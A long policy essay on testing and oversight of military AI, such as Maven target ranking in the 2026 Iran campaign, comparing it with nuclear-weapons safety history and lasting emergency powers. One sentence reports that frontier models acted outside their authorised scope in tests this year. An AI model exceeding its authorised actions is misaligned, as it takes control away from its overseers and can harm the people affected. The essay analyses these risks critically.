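In the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran, US Central Command generated and ranked roughly 1,000 targets using Claude inside software company Palantir's Maven Smart System. The campaign opened at more than twice the speed of the 2003 invasion of Iraq and reached 13,000 strikes over 38 days. War on the Rocks cites these figures as proof of how central AI has become to American warfare, but they measure speed and don't show how many targets Maven identified correctly.

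It would be wrong to apply the 40% error rate from 2024 to the 13,000 strikes. The software may have improved since then, and people review targets before anyone fires. The test also measured how well Maven recognised objects, not how well it ranked targets, which is a different task and can fail in different ways. War on the Rocks, which supports faster AI adoption by the Pentagon, argues that nobody outside the program can tell whether the gap between Maven and human analysts has closed, widened or reversed. The public evidence therefore doesn't show whether early fielding of Maven succeeded or failed in Iran. The Pentagon could resolve much of this uncertainty by repeating the 2024 evaluation and publishing the result.

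The people who review targets may also run short of time. Intelligence officials have set a goal of 1,000 "high-quality" targeting decisions an hour with Maven's help. If twenty officers shared the work, each would have 72 seconds per decision. That may be enough time to confirm that a clear image shows a tank in a field, but probably not to find out whether last year's barracks is now a clinic. Patriot crews trusted software much cruder than a language model, which can make a poor recommendation look convincing with fluent reasons and precise coordinates.

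### Who would run the tests?

The Pentagon now has fewer people to find such problems. The Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation independently oversees tests of whether weapons work under realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth cut its staff roughly in half and gave it seven days to make the change. War on the Rocks reports that the office has since dropped nearly 100 programs from its oversight list.

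The armed services run most of these tests themselves, and the office mainly supervises them. Defenders of the cuts can therefore argue that losing supervisors needn't reduce the number of trials, and that a shorter list lets the office concentrate on the weapons that matter most. But a service that badly wants a weapon has a reason to go easy on it. The Bureau of Ordnance, for example, was judging its own torpedo when it blamed the captains for the failures.

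The amount of testing needed has meanwhile grown. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon raised the number of approved suppliers of frontier models on its most secret networks from one to eight, and Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days of release. Frontier models have also acted outside their authorised scope in tests this year, so testers must check for unrequested actions as well as wrong answers.

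The Chief Digital and AI Office might do some of this testing, since its Responsible AI Division's job is to build trust in AI through assessment, testing and monitoring. *Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Government Accountability Office (GAO) on 14 October 2026, examines how well this arrangement works. A Senate committee had requested the review in a report. GAO chose ten parts of the department, such as military services and defence agencies, and surveyed each about one AI project from the 378 that the department had reported by February 2026.

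A project that reports no operational risks may be safe, or its team may not have looked for any, so it isn't necessarily less worrying than the six projects with known risks, whose teams have at least looked. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* notes that most of the ten projects had taken at least initial steps to set up oversight and apply the department's guidelines.

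GAO also checked the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI. Of the plan's 64 efforts, 29 were still incomplete in April 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). A working council meant to help the services solve shared problems didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that more collaboration could have eased difficulties they had during that gap.

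The Pentagon agreed with both of GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the division's staff shortage. KJZZ reports that it had done neither by 22 October, though it had had only eight days to act. The division's vacancies will probably last through the reorganisation of the Chief Digital and AI Office, which moved in August 2025 from the Deputy Secretary to the under secretary for research and engineering. That under secretary also convenes the Barrier Removal Board, and so is responsible for both the people who should help test AI and the board that can waive the tests.

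None of this proves that an AI system has hurt anyone, because GAO asked officials about their projects but didn't test the systems.

Skipping tests hasn't obviously made the Pentagon fast. Hegseth's January strategy set a July deadline for the first demonstrations of its favoured AI projects, and War on the Rocks reports that the department missed it. Other delays are much longer than most tests. Approval to run software on a government network can take twelve to eighteen months, and a new engineer may wait most of a year for a security clearance. If network approval doesn't come until September, waiving a six-week trial in April won't get the software running any sooner.

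### Why some shortcuts work

A Ukrainian workshop can send out a doubtful radio because pilots soon notice the fault and the workshop can change the next batch. This approach works only if faults can be both noticed and fixed quickly. The Army knew in March 2003 that Patriot had shot down a British aircraft, yet in April Patriot shot down an American one. Fixing the problem required different software, displays and training, which no battery could improvise during the war.

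Crews also need to be free to reject what doesn't work. Nearly all the submarine captains who came to suspect the magnetic exploder asked to deactivate it, and the Navy refused. Some deactivated it anyway at sea, then exaggerated the size of their targets in their reports to explain why they had used so many torpedoes. Deactivating the exploder probably improved their attacks, but their reports gave the Navy false information about the weapon. A Ukrainian crew that gives up on a drone can often ask for another model and tell the maker why they rejected the first.

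If a torpedo fails to explode and a ship escapes, the navy may still sink that ship later. But even a quick correction can't help people killed by the first error, as the crew of the Tornado were. Fielding a system and correcting it in use is therefore reasonable when the likely failure is a lost drone or a bad supply plan, but hard to defend when it is a missile fired at the wrong aircraft.

On these grounds, Maven is closer to Patriot than to the workshop drones. After a strike, analysts can see that a building was destroyed, but they may not learn who was inside for weeks, if ever. Officers can reject a target, but they can't give it much thought if they have a minute for each. The Pentagon could improve this by having a separate team check a sample of each day's targets against later evidence, but it would need more independent testers, and it has cut their numbers.

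## What happened to safety in the nuclear programmes, and does the comparison fit AI?

People on both sides of the survival argument cite the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, but its record is too mixed to fully support either side. The project continued after the emergency that had justified it ended. Supporters of speed point out that a democracy in danger built a terrible weapon in about three years and won the war. Critics point to contaminated islands, patients whom doctors injected with plutonium and bombs that fell out of aircraft, and conclude that haste and secrecy did harm that outlasted the danger.

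### The German bomb

The scientists had good reason to be afraid in 1939. Otto Hahn had discovered nuclear fission in Berlin the previous December. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2022) dates the start of a secret project in the German war office to the end of April 1939. In 1942 the German government decided against an effort on the American scale, but the Allies went on fearing a German bomb until late 1944.

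Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had joined the Manhattan Project so that the Allies could deter Hitler from using an atomic bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 essay, he describes a dinner in March 1944 at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said there that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, then America's allies. Late that year Rotblat learned that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

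His colleagues gave several reasons for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought most of the scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos may have been less simple than he described. Wellerstein (2012), in *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*, reports the biographer Andrew Brown's argument that Rotblat was partly pushed out. He had refused to take British or American nationality, and a dispute over French scientists gave the head of the British team a reason to remove anyone who wasn't British. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) notes that his papers contradict parts of his account. But OSTI's *Joseph Rotblat*, a US Energy Department page, still describes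 him as the only wartime Los Alamos scientist to leave for moral reasons.

Whatever his motives, almost everyone else stayed. Staying wasn't necessarily wrong, because people were still dying in the war with Japan, but it needed a different argument. Japan had about a hundred researchers on its own atomic project and too little uranium, so it was nowhere near a bomb. The Manhattan Project's supporters now wanted to end the war sooner, but Walzer doesn't accept that goal as grounds for a supreme emergency. Nobody had made the work conditional on the German threat, so its supporters didn't have to justify it again when that threat disappeared.

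Ord concludes that the American bomb effort also did a good deal to speed up the Soviet one. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets detailed knowledge of the bomb's design. Between 1957 and 1962 the United States raced again, this time to close a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, even though the Soviets had decided against a large build-up of long-range missiles.

### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

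In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller noticed that an atomic explosion would be hotter than anything people had ever produced. The heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and the energy released might make more nuclei fuse, until the whole atmosphere burned. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the design group, told his superior Arthur Compton. Compton later recalled thinking that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run any risk of ending mankind.

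In terms of the break-even rule, Compton judged *F*, the harm from a failure, to be greater than *L*, the loss from a Nazi victory. He accepted that the Nazi threat was grave, but saw that the weapon might kill more people than the enemy could.

The physicists checked at once and satisfied themselves that such a fire couldn't spread. In August 1946, a year after the first test, Los Alamos physicists wrote up a full version of the argument. It went roughly like this:

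1. A fire in the air spreads only if the heated air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy by radiation. The physicists therefore calculated a safety factor, the energy lost divided by the energy gained. If the factor stays above 1, the fire goes out.
2. Where they lacked measurements, they assumed the worst. They supposed that every direct hit between two nitrogen nuclei caused a reaction, and that all the energy stayed where it could heat more air.
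3. On these assumptions the factor never fell below about 1.6. Even to get it that low, someone would have needed a bomb with a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres, far larger than any then planned.

This method works without an accurate prediction, as long as every guess errs on the side of danger and the physicists haven't missed another way for the fire to spread. They admitted they couldn't quite rule one out and recommended further work. In 1979 a more thorough study found that no explosion could set off a spreading reaction in the earth's air or oceans.

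Ord credits the wartime scientists with taking the danger seriously, but he has doubts about how they checked it. Secrecy ruled out outside review, and the scientists badly wanted the bomb to be possible. He suggests that a second team could have worked on the problem separately, while a "red team" looked for the strongest reasons to stop. Those suggestions seem right. The first test was three years away, so a few more physicists could have spent months on the question without delaying anything.

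That also limits what we can conclude from the episode. Compton said he would give up the bomb if the danger was real, but he never had to. The check hardly delayed the project, so *d*, in the notation used earlier, was close to zero.

German scientists had a similar worry. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg had given him no final answer about whether a chain reaction might run out of control. If Teller had been right, a German test would have killed Americans just as an American one would. Each side therefore had an interest in the other getting the calculation right, but neither could share its own without revealing that it was working on a bomb.

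### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in the Castle Bravo test. The yield was 15 megatons, a thousand times the Hiroshima bomb's. Planners had expected 6 megatons, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), although other accounts give slightly different figures.

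The usual explanation seems to be wrong. It holds that the designers expected the lithium-7 in the fuel to contribute nothing, when it contributed a great deal. Ord repeats it as a reason to distrust the earlier calculation about the atmosphere. It is plausible because between March and July 1954 scientists raised their estimate of how readily lithium-7 produces tritium, a fusion fuel, more than sixfold. But in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, Bates and Chadwick (2024) report that modern calculations at Los Alamos show lithium-7 adding little to the yield. They asked the rival laboratory at Livermore to check, and it got similar results. They suspect another fault in the original calculations, perhaps in the description of materials under extreme pressure, and think the real cause may never be fully understood.

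Ord's general point still holds after this correction, because excellent scientists did get the yield badly wrong. But the comparison with the atmosphere is weaker than he suggests, because the Bravo designers had also calculated an upper limit, and that limit held. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, a report for the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, describe a message of 18 February 1954 that gave the largest yield the designers thought possible. The message said this yield "should be allowed for in safety considerations", and the bomb produced about that much. The test's scientific commander, William Ogle, had already ordered aircraft to keep a distance based on an even larger yield, which may have saved their crews.

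Months before the test, scientists had predicted the fallout by scaling up measurements from a Nevada explosion thousands of times smaller. Their map showed the inhabited islands well clear of danger, but the planners had little confidence in it. The planners also paid too little attention to radioactive material in the top of the mushroom cloud, which fell on Rongelap and Rongerik. Kunkle and Ristvet conclude that these islands would have been contaminated even if the bomb had exploded with its planned yield.

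They also reject the story, which came from Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, that the wind had shifted unexpectedly. The forecast for the important upper winds was off by only about 10 degrees, which is within normal error. (A report for a defence agency has some reason to go easy on the test's organisers. But blaming a missing mechanism is hardly a flattering defence, and it fits the photographs of the cloud.)

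The team was ready by late February but had orders not to set off the first explosion before 1 March, even though the weather would have been somewhat better on the 27th or 28th. The scientific head of the task force complained afterwards that he would rather prepare a bomb as early as possible and fire it when the weather suited. The same advice could apply to deadlines for fielding software.

The National Security Archive describes how secrecy added to the harm. American forces evacuated 236 Marshall Islanders two days after the test, though Strauss later claimed that the evacuation was immediate. The fallout also reached 23 Japanese fishermen whose boat was 14 miles outside the official danger area. The purpose of that area was to keep foreigners from learning about the bomb, not to protect health. One fisherman died in September of a liver disease that the radiation may have made worse.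 American specialists wouldn't tell the crew's doctors what was in the ash. The US government did not compensate the exposed islanders until the mid-1960s.

### Patients who weren't told

Some of the harm from the nuclear programmes was deliberate. An editorial in the Los Angeles Times (1995) describes experiments from 1944 to 1974 in which government-funded scientists injected people with plutonium and radium and gave radioactive drinks to pregnant women. President Clinton set up a committee in 1994 to investigate, and apologised when it reported in October 1995.

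Between 1945 and 1947, doctors injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium as part of safety research. They wanted to know how fast the body gets rid of it, so that they could set exposure limits for the workers who handled it. The committee's report, in the Department of Energy's *Human Radiation Experiments*, finds that all but one of the patients were probably never told that the injections couldn't benefit them, so they are unlikely to have consented.

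Thousands of workers were at risk, and the doctors expected no immediate harm to the patients, but neither fact explains why nobody asked for the patients' consent, which would have taken an afternoon. The obstacle was that the word "plutonium" was secret, and this was a weak excuse after 1945. In April 1947 an Atomic Energy Commission memorandum ordered officials to keep documents about experiments on humans classified because they might upset the public or lead to lawsuits.

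In a passage quoted by FYI's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995), the committee judged that the radiation had probably done less damage than "the initial secrecy, however well motivated", and the later failures to be honest. The experiments ran from 1944 to 1974, longer than any emergency lasted, and they show how a wartime habit can spread to research with no deadline.

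### Locks on the warheads

By 1960 the United States had placed nuclear weapons with allies across Europe. Members of Congress who toured the bases that winter found allied aircraft loaded with American bombs and a single American soldier guarding them with a rifle. Engineers offered an electronic lock that kept a weapon from working until someone entered a code, and in June 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for the weapons in Europe.

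Many officers disliked the idea of putting code locks on nuclear weapons, as Eric Schlosser describes in his history *Command and Control* (2013). Their objection was a form of the survival argument. A lock might jam, or an attack might kill the people who knew the codes, and a weapon that couldn't be fired wouldn't deter an attack. This was a serious argument in the years when a Soviet missile could reach Washington in half an hour. The Navy's missile submarines had no comparable locks until the 1990s and relied instead on procedures that required several crew members. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, claimed that the Air Force set the codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros until 1977 so that they wouldn't delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this.

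A code does not protect a bomb in a crash or a fire. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer who reviewed the accident in 1969 concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of them from exploding. In 1966 in Spain, and in 1968 in Greenland, the conventional explosives in American bombs went off after crashes and scattered plutonium.

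Later in 1968 the Pentagon required new weapons to have no more than a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear explosion in an accident. Engineers at Sandia, another weapons laboratory, met this standard with two kinds of part. A "strong link" blocks the firing current until it receives a signal that stray current is unlikely to imitate. A "weak link" is an essential part that fails early in a fire, disabling the bomb before the strong link can give way. The first weapon with both entered service in 1977. Many older weapons stayed in service without them, because a refit cost money and took weapons away from the forces. In 1990 the defence secretary finally took one older missile off bombers on alert, partly because of what a fire might do to it.

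Defenders of this pace can point out that no accident with a nuclear weapon has ever caused a nuclear explosion, but that record is only partly reassuring. The Pentagon lists 32 serious accidents with American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. If each had carried a 9% chance of a nuclear explosion, there would have been about a one-in-twenty chance that none of them caused one. Some of the weapons had no nuclear core installed at the time, so the record is even weaker evidence of safety.

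Safety measures can also create new dangers. The political scientist Scott Sagan points out in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that the bomber that crashed in Greenland was there to watch over an early-warning radar. If the radar went silent, the bomber's crew could tell headquarters whether the Soviets had attacked. The mission was meant to prevent a false alarm, but if one of the bomber's own bombs had exploded near the base, headquarters might have mistaken the accident for a Soviet attack.

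### Two navies

The US Navy shows that a military can keep strict standards and still be first. Hyman Rickover, who ran its reactor programme for three decades, interviewed officers himself and insisted on rigorous training and inspection, and the Navy has never reported a reactor accident. His engineers built a full-size reactor on land in Idaho while shipbuilders were working on the *Nautilus*, and in 1953 they ran it long enough to have taken a submarine across the Atlantic. The *Nautilus* put to sea under nuclear power in January 1955, more than three years before the first Soviet nuclear submarine.

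Soviet leaders hurried their first nuclear missile submarine, K-19, into service to catch up with the United States. On 4 July 1961 one of its reactors lost its cooling water in the North Atlantic. The submarine had no backup cooling system, so sailors went into the reactor compartment to build one out of spare pipes. They succeeded, but eight of them died of radiation sickness within weeks.

This comparison sets the best American programme beside one of the worst Soviet boats, and the Americans had more money and an early lead. The US Army may be a better comparison for the US Navy, because both had the same government and the same enemy. In January 1961 a small Army reactor in Idaho exploded after someone pulled a control rod too far out by hand, and all three men on duty died. The Navy's standards also had gaps. In 1963 the submarine *Thresher* sank with 129 people aboard, probably after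 a pipe failed, and the Navy then extended strict inspection to the parts that keep the sea out.

Rickover's record shows that strict standards and speed can go together, but not that they always will. He saved time by testing the land reactor while the ship was under construction, which takes money and planning but doesn't require skipping tests.

### Whom the checks protected

Urgency alone doesn't explain which safety checks were kept. The physicists examined the danger to the atmosphere during a world war, while the experiments on patients continued for decades after it ended.

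Safety seems to have depended more on who would suffer from a failure and who would bear the burden of preventing it. Igniting the atmosphere would have killed the physicists and their families. Ogle's safety distances protected his own aircrews, and Rickover's sailors slept near the reactor. The Marshall Islanders and the hospital patients had no part in the decisions. The locks burdened the officers who might need the weapons, but mostly benefited civilians who didn't know the weapons were nearby.

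This pattern comes from only a handful of cases, and the bomber crews don't fit it well, since they flew for years with weapons that could have killed them. But it suggests that when a ministry wants to relax a rule for AI, the first thing to check is who could be harmed and whether the ministry would hear from them. Soldiers will complain loudly about a faulty drone that flies back at them, but the ministry may never hear from a family whose house a targeting program has mistaken for a barracks.

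### Where AI differs

The physicists could calculate a limit on the risk of igniting the atmosphere because they knew what a fire needs to spread. Nobody has a similar equation for a language model, so engineers mostly have to test it on many cases and count the failures. As with Patriot's mistakes, showing that a fault is very rare takes a huge number of trials without a failure. To show that a fault occurs in fewer than one in a million requests, engineers would need about three million requests without one.

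Nuclear calculations were less certain than this contrast implies, though. At Bravo, the yield stayed within the calculated limit, but the fallout forecast failed because it left out most of the relevant factors. AI testers face this problem of omission much more often, since they can't list all the ways a model might go wrong. They can sometimes limit the damage from outside the model, for example by allowing a program only to recommend supply routes, so that it can't fire a missile even if it is faulty.

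Officials should also be careful with the word "conservative". Ord describes how Enrico Fermi thought in 1939 that the conservative course was to play down the chance of a chain reaction, while Leo Szilard thought it was to assume one would happen and take precautions. Ord has seen the same confusion in debates about AI, where developers call it conservative to expect slow progress and safety researchers use the word for expecting fast progress. Szilard's meaning is the useful one for decisions about safety.

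**Storage and daily use.** No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and when the International Court of Justice considered threats to a state's survival in 1996, it treated nuclear use as a last resort. Most nuclear safety work therefore concerns weapons in storage, in transport or on alert. Military AI, by contrast, is used all day. If each of GenAI.mil's 1.5 million daily users makes ten requests, a fault that occurs once in a million requests will appear about fifteen times a day.

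In one way this makes AI easier to test. At that rate, ordinary use would supply the three million requests in five hours, though someone would have to check the answers. Nuclear engineers could never gather evidence like that, because they could not crash a thousand loaded bombers as a test. But testing a model on office requests shows little about how it would behave in a war. Like a nuclear weapon, a missile-warning program may be in service for years without the event it was built for ever happening.

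**State monopoly and commercial supply.** The US government owned the Manhattan Project and could decide what to build and who could know about it. The best AI models come from competing companies, which sell similar products to banks and schools. The government can't control the pace alone, but it can get more help from outside researchers, who can examine any model on public sale. Nobody outside the Manhattan Project could check Teller's calculations. Much of this advantage is lost if the military version of a model is classified or behaves differently from the public one.

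Materials were also easier to control, at least at first. By the end of the war, the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade uranium ore. Ord thinks this control couldn't have lasted, because low-grade ore is plentiful. States can try to restrict advanced chips in much the same way, but once a company has published a model, anyone can copy it.

Retiring older nuclear bombs or fitting them with better safety parts took decades, but a company can correct a fault in an AI model and send the new version everywhere within days. That speed weakens any argument that AI needs nuclear-style approval for every change.

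An update can also introduce faults. An AI model that passed testing in March may behave differently after an update in April, so staff have to test it again, whereas a bomb that passed inspection in 1980 was much the same in 1985, apart from ageing.

**Shared flaws.** The Goldsboro crash involved two bombs, but a flaw in an AI model is present in every copy, so the same mistake can occur in many places at once. Suppose an army has 1,000 drones and each has a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, about ten drones will fail each day, and the army will hardly notice. If the failures all depend on one hidden flaw that an enemy has a 1% chance of triggering each day, the average loss is still ten drones a day, but the army loses none on most days and all 1,000 about once in a hundred days.

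This difference is real, but people exaggerate it. Bombs of the same design also shared its flaws, and Bravo's fallout spread beyond the test site. An army can also reduce the danger by using several different models, though models trained on much the same data may share some mistakes.

### An AI Manhattan Project?

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made an AI version of the Manhattan Project its first recommendation. It wanted Congress to fund a programme to race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at most mental work. The commission's reason was competition with China rather than an attack.

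A year later President Trump compared his Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. Under the mission, the Department of Energy is to combine its supercomputers and scientific data so that AI can speed up research. Here the comparison is mostly about scale. A government can spend heavily and hire the best people without lowering any safety standard, and much of what people admire in the Manhattan Project was this kind of spending and hiring. Ord describes how its managers pursued several ways of making a bomb at once because they had less time than money. Two very different bombs were ready within three days of each other. A government in a hurry could likewise pay to run AI tests in parallel.

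*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, makes the best-known case against an AI Manhattan Project. They argue that a programme to win a decisive lead would need huge data centres that a rival could see and thousands of staff it could recruit as spies. A rival that expected to end up at the winner's mercy would sabotage the programme, or the two states might fight. They expect the great powers to deter each other instead, because each can threaten to disable any project that comes too close to dominance. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

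So they reject one nuclear comparison and rely on another. Wartime history gives them some support. The Soviets penetrated the Manhattan Project despite its secrecy, and the Allies repeatedly sabotaged Germany's only supply of heavy water, which its scientists wanted for a reactor. But sabotage worked well there because the Germans depended on a single source. They had measured the properties of graphite wrongly, ruled it out as an alternative and never found their mistake. An AI company can spread its work over many data centres, and a rival may not be able to tell when a project is close to success. Deterrence is unreliable if neither side knows what would provoke an attack, and an attack on a data centre could start a war.

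An agreement would be safer if states could check compliance, and they may eventually be able to do so for the largest AI training runs. During the war, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr proposed a similar kind of cooperation, bringing the Soviets in as partners before the bomb was finished in the hope of avoiding an arms race. Roosevelt was interested, but Churchill distrusted the Soviets and blocked the plan. Nobody knows whether it would have worked. With hindsight, Ord thinks it had relatively little downside, because Soviet spies were already sending the secrets home. A government whose rival is about seven months behind in AI has less to lose by talking early than it may think, provided it doesn't hand over the models themselves.

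## Do emergency exceptions become permanent?

The Manhattan Project outlasted the German threat that had justified it. The survival argument's fifth premise is that a state can avoid this by confining an exception to the emergency and restoring the old standard afterwards. Critics doubt that governments often do so. They think emergency powers work like a ratchet, growing in a crisis and not returning to their earlier level.

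The American economist Robert Higgs gave the idea its best-known form in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of how the US government grew. He argued that the government shrank after each great crisis, but never to the size it would have been without the crisis. US federal spending rose from about $0.7 billion in 1916 to $18.5 billion in 1919, then fell to $2.9 billion by 1925, which after inflation was still about two and a half times the prewar level. Interest on the war debt accounts for a good part of that increase. Higgs cared more about what people would accept than about money. Once officials had run the railways in one crisis, it seemed less strange for them to take over an industry in the next.

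Oren Gross, a law professor, made a related argument about law in his 2003 article "Chaos and Rules". Emergency powers rest on the assumption that a state can keep emergencies separate from normal times. Gross thinks this assumption fails because each crisis starts with the powers left over from the last one. The Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben went further in *State of Exception*, published in English in 2005, claiming that emergency rule has become the ordinary way of governing modern states. His starkest example is the decree of February 1933 that suspended Germany's constitutional freedoms. Hitler never repealed it, so the Third Reich was legally in a state of emergency for all twelve years. It's hard to say what evidence would count against a claim as broad as Agamben's. Higgs and Gross are more useful here because they describe a process that one can look for in particular cases.

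### How the ratchet turns

The process usually starts when officials apply a power to lesser dangers than the one that justified it, which they may be able to do without changing the law. France lets the authorities use AI to analyse camera footage of events at particular risk of terrorism or serious violence. *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), by La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group that opposes the technology, points out that the authorities have found such a risk at Taylor Swift concerts, football matches and a music awards show. The risk can be real, since terrorists have attacked concerts and plotted against Swift's own shows in Vienna. But if every large crowd qualifies, the condition no longer does much to limit where the authorities can use the technology.

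Police then train staff on the new tool, and companies hire engineers and look for more customers. Public Sénat's *« L’IA, j’y crois beaucoup »* reports that at a French Senate hearing in March 2026, one senator called for a clear legal framework for AI video analysis, partly to stop French suppliers such as Thales from moving abroad. After a few years, most people who understand a power well either use it or sell the equipment for it.

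Anyone who ends an emergency power also risks blame for the next attack. Suppose there is a 5% chance of an attack next year whether or not the power continues. A minister who ends it has a 5% chance of being blamed for an attack that would have happened anyway, while a minister who renews it needlessly runs almost no risk. On 14 July 2016, President François Hollande announced that France's state of emergency, in force since the Paris attacks of the previous November, would end on 26 July. That evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. Within hours, Hollande said he would extend the emergency, because ending it was no longer politically possible even though it had not prevented the attack.

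Renewals gradually become routine. A first renewal usually gets a debate, but by the tenth, officials may change only the date on last year's text. A 1976 US law requires both houses of Congress to consider every six months whether to end each national emergency, but neither house voted on ending one until 2019.

By then the power may have spread to new uses. Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Divided Over Renewal of U.S. Surveillance Program as Deadline Nears* (2026) quotes EPIC's complaint about Section 702, the American law on intercepting foreigners' communications. EPIC says Congress passed it as a temporary power against terrorism and that agencies now also use it against drug trafficking and in cybersecurity. A power can even grow while its uses on paper stay the same. More than two dozen groups wrote to congressional leaders in November 2026 that AI makes it "cheaper and easier than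 ever" to analyse Americans' data, as reported in Banner and Backbone's *Will Congress Renew Warrantless Spying Before Democrats Take Over?*

The people involved at each step are acting reasonably given their own position, so this process doesn't require bad faith. One step doesn't force the next, so finding out how often exceptions become permanent requires looking at the historical record.

### Powers that were meant to end

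| Power | Began | Promised end | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act | November 1974 | After six months, unless renewed | Parliament renewed or replaced it until a permanent law took over in 2001 |
| US national emergency over Iran | November 1979 | After a year, unless renewed | Every president since has renewed it |
| Sixteen expiring sections of the US Patriot Act | October 2001 | December 2005 | Congress made fourteen permanent in 2006; the other two lapsed in March 2020 |
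| Section 702 surveillance (US) | July 2008 | December 2012 | Congress renewed it until June 2026, when it lapsed; collection continues |
| French state of emergency | November 2015 | After twelve days, unless extended | It ended in November 2017, but a new law kept several of its powers |
| French AI video surveillance | May 2023 | March 2025 | It lapsed for almost a year, returned in 2026 and now runs to the end of 2030 |

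All of these powers outlasted their first promised end, but for different reasons. President Carter declared the Iranian emergency after students seized the American embassy in Tehran, and Iran released the hostages in January 1981. The emergency remains in force largely because Congress made many economic sanctions depend on a declared emergency. A president who wants to keep Iranian government property frozen has to keep declaring one. Calling this routine renewal an emergency is a poor use of the word, but it doesn't show that presidents keep gaining power over Americans.

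The British case fits the theory better. Parliament passed the act eight days after bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people, and the Home Secretary, Roy Jenkins, called its powers draconian. Police could hold a suspect for up to seven days without charge. In 1984 Parliament extended the powers of arrest, which it had designed for Northern Irish terrorism, to international terrorism. The permanent law came after the 1998 peace agreement had largely ended the violence that prompted the act. But the violence had continued for most of the years in which Parliament renewed the act, so the renewals were not obviously wrong. In 1998 Parliament also let one of the harshest powers lapse, the power of ministers to ban people from Great Britain.

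France's 2017 law kept some emergency powers in a milder form. Police now need a judge's approval to search a home for counterterrorism reasons, which they did not need during the emergency. Parliament set an end date for these powers, then postponed it, and in 2021 made them permanent.

The Patriot Act sections that ended were among the most contested. The government had used one of them to secretly collect Americans' phone records in bulk, which Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. Congress stopped the bulk collection in 2015. Most of the fourteen permanent sections never caused that kind of argument, either because they were sensible or because fewer people knew what the government did with them.

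### What happened when Section 702 expired

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows American agencies to collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. Many of those foreigners write to Americans, so the databases also contain Americans' messages, which the FBI can search. Congress first authorised the programme in 2008 (CBS News, *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring due to inaction*, 2026) and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024.

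The last of those renewals ran out in April 2026. President Trump wanted another eighteen months, citing military operations in Iran as one reason, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Leaves Contentious Spy Law on the Brink of Expiration* (2026). House leaders lost votes on that and on a five-year renewal, so Congress extended the law by ten days, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Congress extends controversial surveillance powers for 10 days* (2026). Congress then extended it again, to 12 June, as Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026) reports. The House rejected a third extension by 218 votes to 198, and the law lapsed.

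Supporters of the law had warned of disaster if it lapsed. Hegseth said a lapse would be "devastating to our national security", according to Homeland Security News Wire's critical article *FISA Section 702 Lapsed on Friday* (2026). In *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves*, Shutt reports that Senator Tom Cotton thought even a few weeks without the law could have severe or fatal consequences. If an attack had followed, the members who voted no would have been reminded of these warnings.

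But the surveillance continued. A special court approves the programme once a year, and under the statute an approval already in force remains valid after a lapse. The court issued its latest approval in March, so agencies can keep collecting communications until 17 March 2027. In November the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* He still wanted a renewal soon, in case companies refused to cooperate.

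Congress did let a major intelligence power expire, which is arguably a victory for end dates, but nobody had shown that the country no longer needed the programme. Many Democrats voted no because they objected to Trump's choice of acting intelligence director. The collection continued despite the lapse, whose main effect so far has been to give reformers leverage. Representative Jim Himes, who favours a quick renewal, expects a "very different 702" if the matter waits for the new Congress, when his fellow Democrats will have a House majority. Senator Mark Warner wants to attach the renewal to a larger bill. Reform groups fear that this will be the annual defence bill, because members could then oppose the surveillance only by voting against the whole defence budget.

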